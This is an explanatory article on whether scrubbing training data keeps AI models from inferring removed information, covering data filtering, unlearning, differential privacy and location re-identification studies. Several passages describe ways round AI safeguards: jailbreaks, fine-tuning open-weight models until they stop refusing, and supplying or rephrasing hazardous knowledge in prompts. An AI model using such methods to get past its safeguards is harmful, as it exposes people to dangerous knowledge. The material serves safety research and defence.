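# Whether removing information from training data stops AI models from inferring it

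## What scrubbing is and what it is meant to prevent

Scrubbing means deleting, masking, coarsening or adding noise to parts of a dataset before an AI model trains on it or reads it. Developers do it to keep some information, the target, from the model or its users. It does not always work, because other parts of the data can reveal the target. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented forum comment about a "nasty intersection on my commute", where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment contains no place name, as if a privacy tool had deleted it. In a hook turn, a driver turns across the road from the outermost lane instead of the innermost one. Few places let cars do this, and Melbourne is the best known. When Staab and colleagues gave the comment to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, it answered Melbourne and cited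 the hook turn as its reason.

Removing the name made little difference, because anyone who knows Australian roads could work it out, and so could a model trained on enough text about them.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on documents split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, street layouts, chemistry and some passages word for word, all mixed together. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can locate one training example in the parameters and delete it like a row in a database. Engineers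 can, however, search the training dataset and remove items from it, which is why scrubbing the data before training is appealing.

Privacy, copyright and safety are all reasons to remove information from training data. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read that right as covering trained models as well as files, though lawyers still argue about this. Copyright holders object to models that reproduce their works. Some knowledge, such as how to design a new virus, seems too dangerous to give to every user.

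### Kinds of scrubbing

The crudest method is to delete whole records, such as every post by one user, every page from one website, or every extra copy of an article.

Masking keeps the record but hides the words that reveal personal information. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial masking tool from Microsoft's Azure service. They set it to replace with an asterisk any location, address, person, organisation, event, date, age, number or sum of money that it detected with more than 40% confidence. The tool masked even the word "husband".

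Coarsening replaces an exact value with a vaguer one that is still true, so that "aged 47" becomes "in their forties" and a street becomes a district. It is often used on location traces, where a few known points can be enough to single out one person. Adding noise makes a value slightly inaccurate, for instance by moving each point on a map a random distance. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation outputs, usually relies on noise of a calculated size.

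In pretraining data filtering, developers choose a subject they don't want the model to learn, score documents by how much they cover it, and remove those that score high before the model's main training. This also discards a lot of harmless text. A finer version removes only the words related to the subject. It keeps the harmless text, but it also keeps the context around the removed words, and context revealed the city in the Melbourne example.

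Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of current practice. It describes a language model with 501 billion parameters that anyone can download. Beam's main training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The web portion began as 245 billion raw pages, of which 97 billion documents remained after exact copies were removed. Near-duplicate removal, hand-built rules and quality classifiers then cut the English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to under 10 trillion. Nearly all of this filtering was meant to improve quality. The report covers scrubbing meant to keep the model from learning certain information in one paragraph of its safety chapter. Engineers removed duplicates to limit memorisation, ran automated filters to "detect, remove, or redact" unwanted content, including pornography and needless categories of personal data, and scrubbed sensitive personal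 identifiers from all the pretraining data. Reflection promises filtering tailored to individual harms in the future. The paragraph gives no error rates, although the report gives them for its detector of blank scanned pages (98.2% precision, 96.5% recall).

Reflection also scrubbed its training data of the contents of the tests it would later use to grade the model, a target unrelated to privacy or danger. Engineers deleted any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any test item. This rule catches copies but can miss a thoroughly reworded test question. For competitive programming problems, which came in at a later training stage, the engineers also compared texts by meaning to catch paraphrases, and used a language model to judge whether a training solution would solve a test problem with only mechanical changes.

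### What developers want to hide

Sometimes scrubbing is meant to hide who a record is about. For example, a phone company removes names from its customers' location records before sharing them. The danger is re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to the person it describes.

In other cases the target is a trait, such as a person's home city, income or health. Attribute inference means working out a trait from text or data that does not state it. Staab and colleagues studied it for eight traits, including age, occupation and place of birth. Inferred traits can also help identify a person. An attacker who has worked out somebody's location, sex and date of birth from anonymous posts can look for a match in public records such as American voter rolls. A match would link the mental health problems mentioned in those posts to a named person.

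Developers may also want to remove general facts and skills that aren't tied to a particular person, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. In these cases it is hard even to decide what to delete. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of the character it can find and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Or it could remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well work, but the model would lose far more knowledge than the developer intended.

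A target can come back at two different moments. It can happen during training: no single document contains the target, but the parameters adjust to all the documents together and can come to encode something that follows from them jointly. A model that later uses such a conclusion without any reminder in the prompt is doing what researchers call out-of-context reasoning. It can also happen after training, when a finished model reads text that somebody has scrubbed. The hook-turn comment is a case of this, since it reached GPT-4 in a prompt. (Engineers call any running of a trained model "inference", which muddies the discussion. The sense that matters for scrubbing is the everyday one, working out something that nobody stated.)

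Users can type anything into the prompt, however carefully a developer scrubs the training data. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model derives a recipe from the chemistry it still has. The researchers call this ununlearning and argue that it would work even on a model that never saw the deleted text. Their case rests on examples, and they report no experiments. Their conclusion follows if the remaining chemistry is sufficient and the model reasons well enough to use it, but those are large assumptions.

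### Redundant signals and deducible facts

The hook turn is a redundant signal, something left in the data that correlates with the target and so helps to recover it. Redundant signals shift the odds. Somebody who complains about hook turns probably lives in Melbourne, but could be a visitor or a driver from one of the few other places that have them. If the same person also mentions trams and football, Melbourne becomes more likely.

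A deducible fact follows from other facts left in the data, so a good enough reasoner needs no direct statement of it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a small example with fictitious people. The target is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Delete that sentence, but leave in that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and anyone can put the two together. Formally, let $K$ be the set of known facts, $R$ a set of rules for deriving new ones, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that one can reach from $K$ by applying the rules over and over. Deleting a set of facts $U$ really hides the target $k$ only if

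$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

$U$ must contain $k$ and also break every chain of reasoning that leads to $k$. There is usually more than one way to do that. Here, deleting either the marriage or the paternity would be enough. In their made-up network of 100 people and 48 family rules, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions for more than half of the facts.

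The study examined unlearning, the attempt to remove facts from a model after training, but the same condition applies to a dataset. The four unlearning methods tested could easily suppress a target fact on its own. When they had to break the chains of facts that support it, they either left too many of those facts in place or removed more than 20% of the unrelated ones to eliminate a single target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as reasoning backward from the target to the premises that must be removed.

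The rule in the family example is certain only inside the invented world. In a real family, Xavier might have had Wyatt with somebody else, which would make Camila Wyatt's stepmother. The two remaining facts would therefore be only a very strong redundant signal. Whether facts like these support a deduction or only give a strong signal depends on how far one can trust the rules.

It still matters a great deal whether a target can be inferred from the remaining data. If someone deletes every copy of a password made of twelve random lower-case letters, nothing in the remaining data favours it over the other strings of that kind, of which there are about 95 quadrillion, so even a superb reasoner can only guess. But if someone deletes every statement and proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, anyone who still has ordinary arithmetic can prove it again. If the square root of 2 were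 equal to $p/q$ in lowest terms, then $p^2 = 2q^2$, so $p$ would be even. Writing $p = 2r$ gives $q^2 = 2r^2$, so $q$ would be even too, which contradicts "lowest terms". Preventing this inference would require deleting arithmetic as well.

Shumailov and colleagues make the same point with animals. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who wants to forbid tigers can delete the definition of "tiger", but all the properties that define a tiger remain, because the definitions of "cat" and "zebra" also use them.

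Most real targets can be partly inferred from other information. A phone number is nearly random, but its area code may follow from the owner's city. Bogen and colleagues warn that a model could still generate a deleted number from its general knowledge of phone numbers. That is true, but the correct number reveals little if it is mixed in with thousands of wrong ones. People also acquired much general knowledge mostly by experiment, such as how poisonous a compound is or which of forty plausible recipes works. If every record of the experiment is gone, reasoning may narrow the options without settling the answer.

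### Memorisation and inference

Memorisation has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. For Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a model has memorised a specific training sequence when it assigns that sequence unusually high probability. The probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

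$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_t q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}).$$

High probability alone does not show that a model has memorized a passage, because a capable model also gives high probability to predictable text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare results on training text with results on similar text from outside the training data. OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, could exactly reproduce the next ten tokens of about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on. It did so about a quarter as often for passages it had not trained on, and those matches cannot come from memory.

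By this definition, a model cannot have memorised anything that was absent from its training data, near-copies included, so thorough deletion prevents memorisation. An older measure helps show how hard thorough deletion is. A string is k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most k training documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that memorisation is more worrying when k is low, as with a name and phone number found in two or three documents, than when k is high, as with a common word. A low k also means there are few copies to delete, if someone knows to look for them. Earlier experiments cited by Staab and colleagues found that repetition makes memorisation more likely, which is why Reflection lists removing duplicates as a safety measure.

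Memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, but a model can draw inferences from any text it is shown, according to Staab and colleagues. Bogen and colleagues describe a case of inference without memorisation. A company retrains its model from scratch without one person's records, but the new model still trains on the records of many similar people. When a user enters that person's address and demographic details, which may be public, the model's answer reveals something about the person's health. Deleting the person's records doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the pattern from other people's records.

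## Three views of what scrubbing can achieve

Researchers who write about scrubbing tend to hold one of three views. On the leakage view, a model can infer the target from the data that remain. On the ignorance view, thorough filtering produces a model that really does not know the target. On the guarantee view, any promise must be about the training procedure or how people use the model, not the content of an edited dataset. People move between these positions. Ilia Shumailov, who argued that users can reintroduce a deleted bomb recipe through the prompt, is also an author of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Two of his coauthors on that paper, Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, ran the experiments that provide the main support for the ignorance view.

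### The leakage view

Researchers who study re-identification assume that an attacker already knows something about the person. Suppose a phone company deletes the names from its location records, and an attacker knows that a colleague was at a dental clinic on Tuesday morning and at a particular school that afternoon. If only one record includes both places at those times, it belongs to the colleague, and the attacker can see everywhere else it shows the colleague went. The name was only one of many details that could identify the colleague. The company can't delete the others without deleting the movements, which are the reason anyone wants the data.

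The same reasoning applies to other targets. Because facts are connected, most targets leave redundant signals or follow from other facts. A scrubber removes only what looks relevant and misses some of it, and a reader can combine what remains with knowledge from elsewhere. If all this holds, scrubbing only delays a reader who is patient enough to recover the target. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes this argument about the text that people type into chatbots. Tools that delete or replace particular words ignore the meaning of the rest of the sentence. They help in some situations but fail against a motivated adversary.

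In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) extended the worry to training. They imagine a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact. Evidence for it may still be spread thinly across many documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If a model could piece the fact together during training, without writing out any reasoning, the developer would have no statement of the fact left to delete and no reasoning to read. The researchers found that models can do this on harmless puzzles, but not reliably.

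The re-identification results from location records don't automatically apply to training, even if all the hints are in the data. The attacker in the phone example is looking for a particular person. Training has no such aim, and it favours combining scattered hints only where that improves the model's predictions.

Readers of O'Brien's posts have objected more broadly that a model could reconstruct what was removed. In 2025 O'Brien announced the results of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. One reader replied that a model filtered this way might fail when asked how to build a bomb, but still help someone who asks for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in every direction in under a second. Shumailov and colleagues had argued something similar. The reader added that the abilities a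 model would need to reconstruct a dangerous fact are the same ones that make it useful, so to prevent the reconstruction a developer would have to remove physics and chemistry or make the model bad at solving problems, and few people would want the resulting model.

The reader conceded that language models might never manage this, since it resembles innovation, which they had been poor at so far. But news reports, fiction and descriptions of experiments might still contain fragments of the dangerous knowledge, leaving the model much less to invent. Another reader thought that any model so easily kept ignorant couldn't be very smart. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the AI company's research with AE Studio on "dual-use" knowledge, which people can use for good or harm. It says some of this knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any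 method to separate the two cleanly.

In a later discussion, someone defended the objection by arguing that people derived every existing dangerous technology once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could do it again. But people needed laboratories and years of measurements, and a better reasoner would need fewer of these but still some. The objection is therefore much stronger for facts that can be deduced than for facts that people learned by trial and error. The concession about innovation is also dated, because models are far more capable now than in 2025.

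### The ignorance view

Companies often try to stop a finished model from using dangerous knowledge, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the parameters, and users can often reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusals. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, an attacker can also fine-tune it (train it further on chosen text) until it stops refusing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, so they would rather keep it from forming during the main training. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of a study it helped produce, gives the intuition that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

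Scrubbing only works if a developer can find the text that contains the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific and engineering facts come from a small subset of the training documents. If they are right, and a filter can catch nearly all of that subset without removing too much other text, the model never learns the facts, so no prompt can extract them from its parameters.

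O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They were trying to explain why other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, whereas filtering biology seemed to work. A model can be rude without any precise information, but it needs precise information to describe a particular laboratory technique. If only a few hundred papers describe that technique, a developer can hope to remove them. They offer this explanation as speculation, and although it fits the existing results, no one had set out to test it.

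The "nearly all" condition is hard to meet, as an old example from Rathi and Radford shows. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents. Some contained a few words of French, such as a quoted sentence in the middle of a paragraph, and the model learned basic French from these fragments. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens to remove such fragments without discarding whole pages of English. The example could also support the leakage view, because it shows how little text a model can learn from.

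Other researchers are also hopeful. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the model kept its beneficial capabilities. Casper put the view most strongly, saying in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

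Some people believe that filtering works and see that as a danger. The position paper *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that censors could use it to keep facts, historical events and viewpoints out of models. According to the paper, a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Taken literally, this claim is wrong for deducible facts, since a model that has never read a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational may still be able to write one. The claim is far more plausible for historical events. If every account of a massacre and every passing reference to it were missing, a model could not deduce the date and the names.

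Even a model that learned nothing about a dangerous subject in training can use information about it from the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. EleutherAI sees this as an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since the company could connect the model to a restricted database for vetted biologists and give everyone else the model without it. With an open-weight model, nobody can control what users put in the prompt.

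### O'Brien's reassessment in 2026

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that data filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because an attacker can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had tested both attacks, but O'Brien now worried that the study had made filtering look too effective. He thought it should have focused on breaking the filtered models instead of showing what filtering could do. He expected aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

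Part of the reason was a change in how people use models. In summer 2025 O'Brien had assumed that an attacker who already has the right papers gains little from a model that reads the same papers. By autumn 2026, although he knows how to code, he was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. An attacker with the right documents might likewise gain a lot from a model that can act on them, even if it learned nothing about the subject in training.

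O'Brien wants developers to find ways of stopping an open-weight model from learning the target after release or reasoning about it in a prompt. He thinks this will take new science, not just scaling up known techniques. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made some progress on the first problem. They trained models on data without medical text and periodically adjusted the parameters to make the models worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed far more medical text to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning than after filtering alone. This result doesn't show whether the models could still reason about medical information in a prompt.

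Some readers disagreed with O'Brien, though none disputed that the two attacks work. One thought the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. O'Brien pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had said that it filtered the model's training data. The reader replied that the downloadable version Moonshot planned to release the following month would probably be inconsequential. Another reader had seen hardly any developers mention filtering and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. A third had become more optimistic about filtering.

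### The guarantee view

The leakage and ignorance views both depend on how much a reader can recover from the remaining data. People who work on guarantees prefer not to rely on this, because someone who scrubs a dataset cannot know what a future attacker will know, which other datasets will be released, or how well next year's models will reason. A promise that nobody can recover the target requires assumptions about all three.

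When a developer trains a model with differential privacy, leaving out one person's data would only slightly change the probability of ending up with any particular model. This guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows, because it depends only on how the developer trained the model. Adding more noise during training increases privacy but makes the model less useful.

The same idea can apply to altering text. *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (2022) responds to older anonymisation methods' failure to protect text by developing a way for people to sanitise their own writing before they send it to a server they don't trust. This is still scrubbing, but the promised protection depends on the known randomness of the changes, so nobody has to judge correctly which words are revealing. *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) tries to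 protect only the sensitive details, and takes the surrounding words into account because protecting the sensitive tokens directly may not be enough.

Brown and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, object to both scrubbing and differential privacy. Each method needs a unit of data to protect and works well when that unit contains everything private about a person, which is seldom true of language. If someone is getting divorced, the news may be in messages from a sister, a friend and a lawyer, and it is hard to decide which text is part of the secret or whose secret it is. A guarantee about one person's messages can hold exactly while other people's messages reveal the divorce.

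Differential privacy also allows a model to infer facts about a person's health from patterns in similar people's records, since it would have learned those patterns without that person's data. It does little to stop a model from learning a chemical recipe that appears in many people's documents. For targets like these, a guarantee has to cover the model's outputs and how people use them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that retraining without certain documents guarantees nothing about the model's outputs, and that people can use even an innocuous output harmfully.

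Controls on outputs can also fail, because a model can refuse to reveal information and still leak it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers put secrets in a model's prompt. The model correctly refused to reveal them, but its answers to harmless requests still carried some information about them. An adversary trained by the researchers extracted complete US Social Security numbers from agents built on two leading models. The researchers suggest that mathematical guarantees on how a model generates text may be necessary. They studied secrets in prompts, so their result is only weak evidence about training data.

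### Where the views part

People who expect leakage think a model can usually recover scrubbed information from related facts, while O'Brien and colleagues think precise knowledge sits in a few removable documents. How much of the target remains after scrubbing seems to depend on how broadly the developer filters. Casper and colleagues report that filters aimed at a whole scientific or engineering field have worked better than filters aimed at a niche topic within one. This would make sense if models infer the target from related knowledge, because a broad filter removes that knowledge too. Anthropic had the same difficulty with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most directly relevant text had a fairly small effect, and the company judged that doing much better would probably have meant losing a broad range of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry.

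A model may also fail to infer the target even when its training data contains everything needed to do so. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether models can piece together complicated facts during training as they do simple ones, and Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that a filter correctly approved. Piecing facts together is easier when the scrubbed text is in the prompt, because a user can give the model one person's posts and tell it what to look for. The model is then in much the same position as the attacker with the phone records.

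More capable models could make filtering either less or more effective. A better model may learn more from a stray sentence and reason further from what it has, which is why O'Brien expects filtering to fail eventually. But a better model can also be used to filter data better, and Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models grow. These claims are compatible because a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one of the same size and still know more about the forbidden subject than a smaller filtered model did. A developer worried about what the model can do for an attacker has to care about the comparison with the smaller filtered model.

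Finally, they disagree about what counts as success. For someone who works on re-identification, one correct match is a failure. EleutherAI asks for less. It wants filtered models to resist tampering and hopes that resistance will be enough against attackers who have little data, but it does not expect the models to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Researchers who want guarantees look for a bound that holds against every attacker, even if it covers a narrower harm. The right standard depends on the target. A single correct inference about one person's secret does irreversible harm, so making the inference ten times as hard may not help that person much. For a weapon that few people have the skill to build, the same increase in difficulty might stop most of those who would try.

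## How few places identify a person

The best evidence for the leakage view comes from phone location records. In the most cited study, *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) examined fifteen months of records on one and a half million people, with the names removed. The records gave each person's location by the hour, and only as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and the hour when the person was there, were enough to single out 95% of them. In a survey of the field, *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019) put the figure for two points at about 50%.

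### How researchers measure uniqueness

Uniqueness is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out by a given number of known points. To measure it, researchers turn each person's records into a trace, which is a set of antenna-hour pairs. They pick a person at random, draw $p$ pairs at random from that person's trace, and search the whole dataset for traces that contain all $p$ pairs. If only that person's own trace matches, the person counts as unique. They repeat this for many people and report the share who were unique.

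In symbols, let $T_v$ be the trace of person $v$ and $P$ the set of $p$ points drawn from one person's trace. The number of matching traces is

$$M(P) = |\{v : P \subseteq T_v\}|,$$

and uniqueness $\varepsilon$ is the probability that $M(P) = 1$.

Each point may appear in thousands of traces, but both may appear together in only one, as with the colleague's dental clinic and school. The points in this test are random, and most come from the places where people spend their days, such as home and work, so the result doesn't depend on an attacker knowing about an unusual trip.

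### Counting in bits

One bit of information halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes

$$\log_2 1{,}500{,}000 \approx 20.5 \text{ bits},$$

so four points must supply about 5 bits each. In other words, each point has to cut the remaining crowd to about a thirty-fifth of its size. That is a low bar, since at any given hour most people in a country are nowhere near a given antenna.

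The true requirement is slightly higher, because with exactly 20.5 bits, one stranger on average would still match by accident. Reducing the chance of an accidental match to 5%, as in the 2013 result, takes about 4.3 more bits, which brings the total to about 6.2 bits per point.

In *There goes Wally*, Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018) measured how much location points help identify a person. They had one day of records from a phone network with more than 30 million users. The network logged an event whenever a phone changed area, requested data or answered a routine check, and whenever its owner called or texted, for an average of 279 events per person. They sorted the events into five-minute windows and 200-metre-wide squares. They then drew points from the traces of 30,000 random users, as if those people had posted their locations anonymously, and searched all the traces for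 matches.

A single point typically narrowed the candidates to about one trace in 100,000, or some 300 people out of 30 million. That is 16.6 bits, far more than 5. A second point narrowed them to about one trace in ten million, or three people. It added only 6.6 bits because people who share one place tend to share others. Most people at a suburban station at eight in the morning, for example, live in the same suburb, and many take the same train. Even so, three points singled out 80% of users and four singled out 95%.

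Pyrgelis and colleagues found that rarely visited places identified people better than busy ones, and that location points from working hours identified them better than points from the middle of the night. People who moved around more were easier to identify. In one test with three points, the users whom the points always singled out had visited an average of 16.7 places that day, compared with 5.5 for those whom the points almost never singled out.

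### Making the data coarser

The obvious remedy is to blur the records. De Montjoye and colleagues merged neighbouring antennas into larger regions and hours into longer windows, and measured uniqueness again each time. They fitted the results with a formula:

$$\varepsilon = \alpha - (v h)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is uniqueness, $v$ is the number of antennas merged into each region, and $h$ is the length of each time window in hours. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve for a given number of known points, and $\beta$ is roughly one tenth.

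In the original data, $v$ and $h$ are both 1, so $(vh)^\beta$ is also 1, and a uniqueness of 0.95 means that $\alpha$ is 1.95. Merging the antennas in pairs without changing the hours makes $vh = 2$. Since $2^{0.1}$ is about 1.07, uniqueness falls from 0.95 to 0.88. Doubling $vh$ again lowers it to 0.80, and a third doubling lowers it to 0.72. With regions of two antennas and windows of five hours, the data are ten times coarser than the original, and four points still single out about 69% of people.

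The exact rate depends on the dataset. In the one-day records, Pyrgelis and colleagues found that time mattered much more than this formula suggests. Lengthening the windows from five minutes to an hour cut four-point uniqueness from 95% to 35%, whereas the formula gives 67% for data twelve times coarser. One likely reason is that a single day has only 24 hourly windows, and most phones appear in many of them. Fifteen months have about 11,000 hourly windows, and a phone logged only when its owner uses it is missing from most of them. Widening the squares from 200 metres to a kilometre made almost no difference, and four points still singled out 92%.

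An attacker can also make up for coarse data by collecting more points. With ten points, Pyrgelis and colleagues could still single out 81% of users at hourly precision, and 64% when the squares were 25 kilometres wide. The figure fell to 1% only when they combined hour-long windows with squares 125 kilometres wide, and data that coarse would be of little use to most people.

### Home and work

A person's home and workplace are particularly easy to learn. In 2009, Golle and Partridge's *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* examined how many American workers share the same pair of home and workplace. They used synthetic records that the Census Bureau had generated for 103 million workers in 42 states, which preserved the real pattern of who lives and works where.

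Whether two places identify a worker depends on how precisely the attacker knows them. If both are known to the census block, which in a city is usually one block of buildings, the typical worker shares the pair with nobody. If they are known to the census tract, an area with about 1,500 resident workers, the typical worker is one of 21 people with the same pair, and 5% of workers have a pair that nobody else shares. If only the counties are known, the typical group has 34,980 people. Singling out one of 103 million workers takes 26.6 bits of information. A pair of counties gives about 11.5 bits, and a pair of tracts gives about 22.

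Knowing both a person's home and workplace is much more revealing than knowing either alone, because 94% of the workers live in one tract and work in another. Blurring home addresses enough to hide people among their neighbours may therefore do little to protect them if the data also includes their workplaces.

Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, found much the same in a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan, after working out which city and dates its publishers had hidden. About 68% of users had a pair of home and work areas that no other user shared. Adding the place they visited most often besides home and work raised this to 91%, and a second such place raised it to 98%.

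### Whether a bigger crowd helps

Critics of these studies argued that uniqueness looks high only because the datasets are small. A trace with no match among a million people might have several among sixty million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of hourly records on a million people. They measured uniqueness in random samples of increasing size. Three points were enough to single out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000, and 93% in a sample of a million. Four points still singled out 98% of the million.

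To study populations larger than a million, they built a model that generates artificial location traces. It gives each imaginary person ten neighbouring antennas and a number of records, then draws the time and place of each record from patterns in the real data. In a simulated population of 60 million, about the population of Italy, four points single out 93% of people.

Because their model could be wrong, Farzanehfar and colleagues also worked out a lower limit that doesn't depend on it. Suppose a random stranger's trace matches your four points with probability $q$. In a dataset of $N$ people, the chance that nobody else matches is $(1-q)^{N-1}$. This chance falls more and more slowly as $N$ grows, and so does its average over everyone in the dataset. A straight line that continues the slope measured at a million people must therefore stay below the real curve. At 60 million people, the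 line gives a lower limit of 22% with four points and 87% with five. The argument assumes that people move independently, which couples and schoolchildren do not, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

The 93% figure is far higher than the 22% figure, and it depends on the model. In 63 variants of the model with different assumptions about how people use their phones, four points always singled out at least 43% of 20 million people. Results also vary between real datasets. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, which used phone records from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised this only to about 80%.

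The claim that large crowds protect people relied partly on an estimate by Khaled El Emam, who specialises in removing identifying details from health data. He had put four-point uniqueness at about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million people. According to Farzanehfar and colleagues, his method treats every record as either unique or identical to exactly one other. A record with a twin will look unique in a sample whenever the twin is left out. They tried the method on their own data, where two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people, a fifth of the full million. If $a$ is the share of truly unique people, then

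$$0.86 = a + (1-a) \times 0.8,$$

since four twins in five would be missing from the sample. This gives $a = 0.3$, but the measured figure for the full million was about 0.7. Farzanehfar and colleagues also prove that the method always gives the lowest estimate possible. The crowd does offer some protection, then, but much less than El Emam thought.

### From a unique trace to a name

None of these studies identified anybody. A unique trace belongs to one person but doesn't include a name. To identify the person, an attacker needs some true points about a named person, the points have to match how the dataset recorded them, and the person has to be in the dataset. The usual test of uniqueness draws the points from the same traces it then searches, so it assumes all three conditions are met.

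Fiore and colleagues call this the best case for an attacker and think it "unlikely to occur in practical settings". If somebody sees you in a café at 9:10, your phone may have last contacted the network at 8:50, from a different antenna. Studies that allowed for such mismatches had lower success rates. One used ten noisy observations to find the right taxi or bus trace, and succeeded about half the time. Another linked between 30% and 60% of users with ten of their check-ins on social networks.

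People missing from the data are a bigger problem for an attacker who wants to identify everyone. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) points out that most records in one dataset are likely to have no counterpart in another from a different source. Suppose an attacker's four points fit two people in the country, the target and a stranger, and a phone company serves one person in five. If the attacker finds exactly one matching trace in the company's data, it is as likely to be the stranger's as the target's, even though it is unique there. This is why Barth-Jones (2015) complained that re-identification research fails to distinguish uniqueness in a sample, uniqueness in the population and the ability to put a name to a record.

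In 2014, Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published a report arguing that de-identification works. They played down the 2013 study because it had not re-identified anyone, and because they thought it hard to learn four places and times about a person. In *No silver bullet*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied that many people reveal such points on social networks, and that two points are often enough. Acquaintances usually know where a person lives and works, and strangers can buy the information from a data broker. De Montjoye later made the same point about social media to the journalist Angwin.

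Narayanan and Felten also explained why the 2013 study named nobody. The study was about how people move, which is a scientific question with a stable answer. They thought it meaningless to estimate the share of people an attacker can name, because that depends on what other data the attacker has. They gave the example of health insurance claims released for a competition. El Emam had put the chance of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%, assuming among other things that an attacker wouldn't know the order of a patient's medical events. Narayanan assumed instead that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and got up to 12.5%.

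ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014) compared Narayanan and Felten to Lord Kelvin, who said that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. In *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle replied that nobody had called de-identification a silver bullet. Their reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't show that location data can be de-identified. According to Narayanan and Felten, Cavoukian and Castro had conceded that there was no known standard for de-identifying it.

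Both sides had a point, because they had different attackers in mind. Cavoukian and Castro were thinking mostly of someone who tries to name everyone in a dataset using free public sources, and 95% uniqueness overstates what that person could do. Narayanan and Felten were also thinking of a jealous spouse or a political rival, who wants one person's record and already knows a lot about that person. The uniqueness figures are a fair guide to what that attacker could do, provided the target is in the data.

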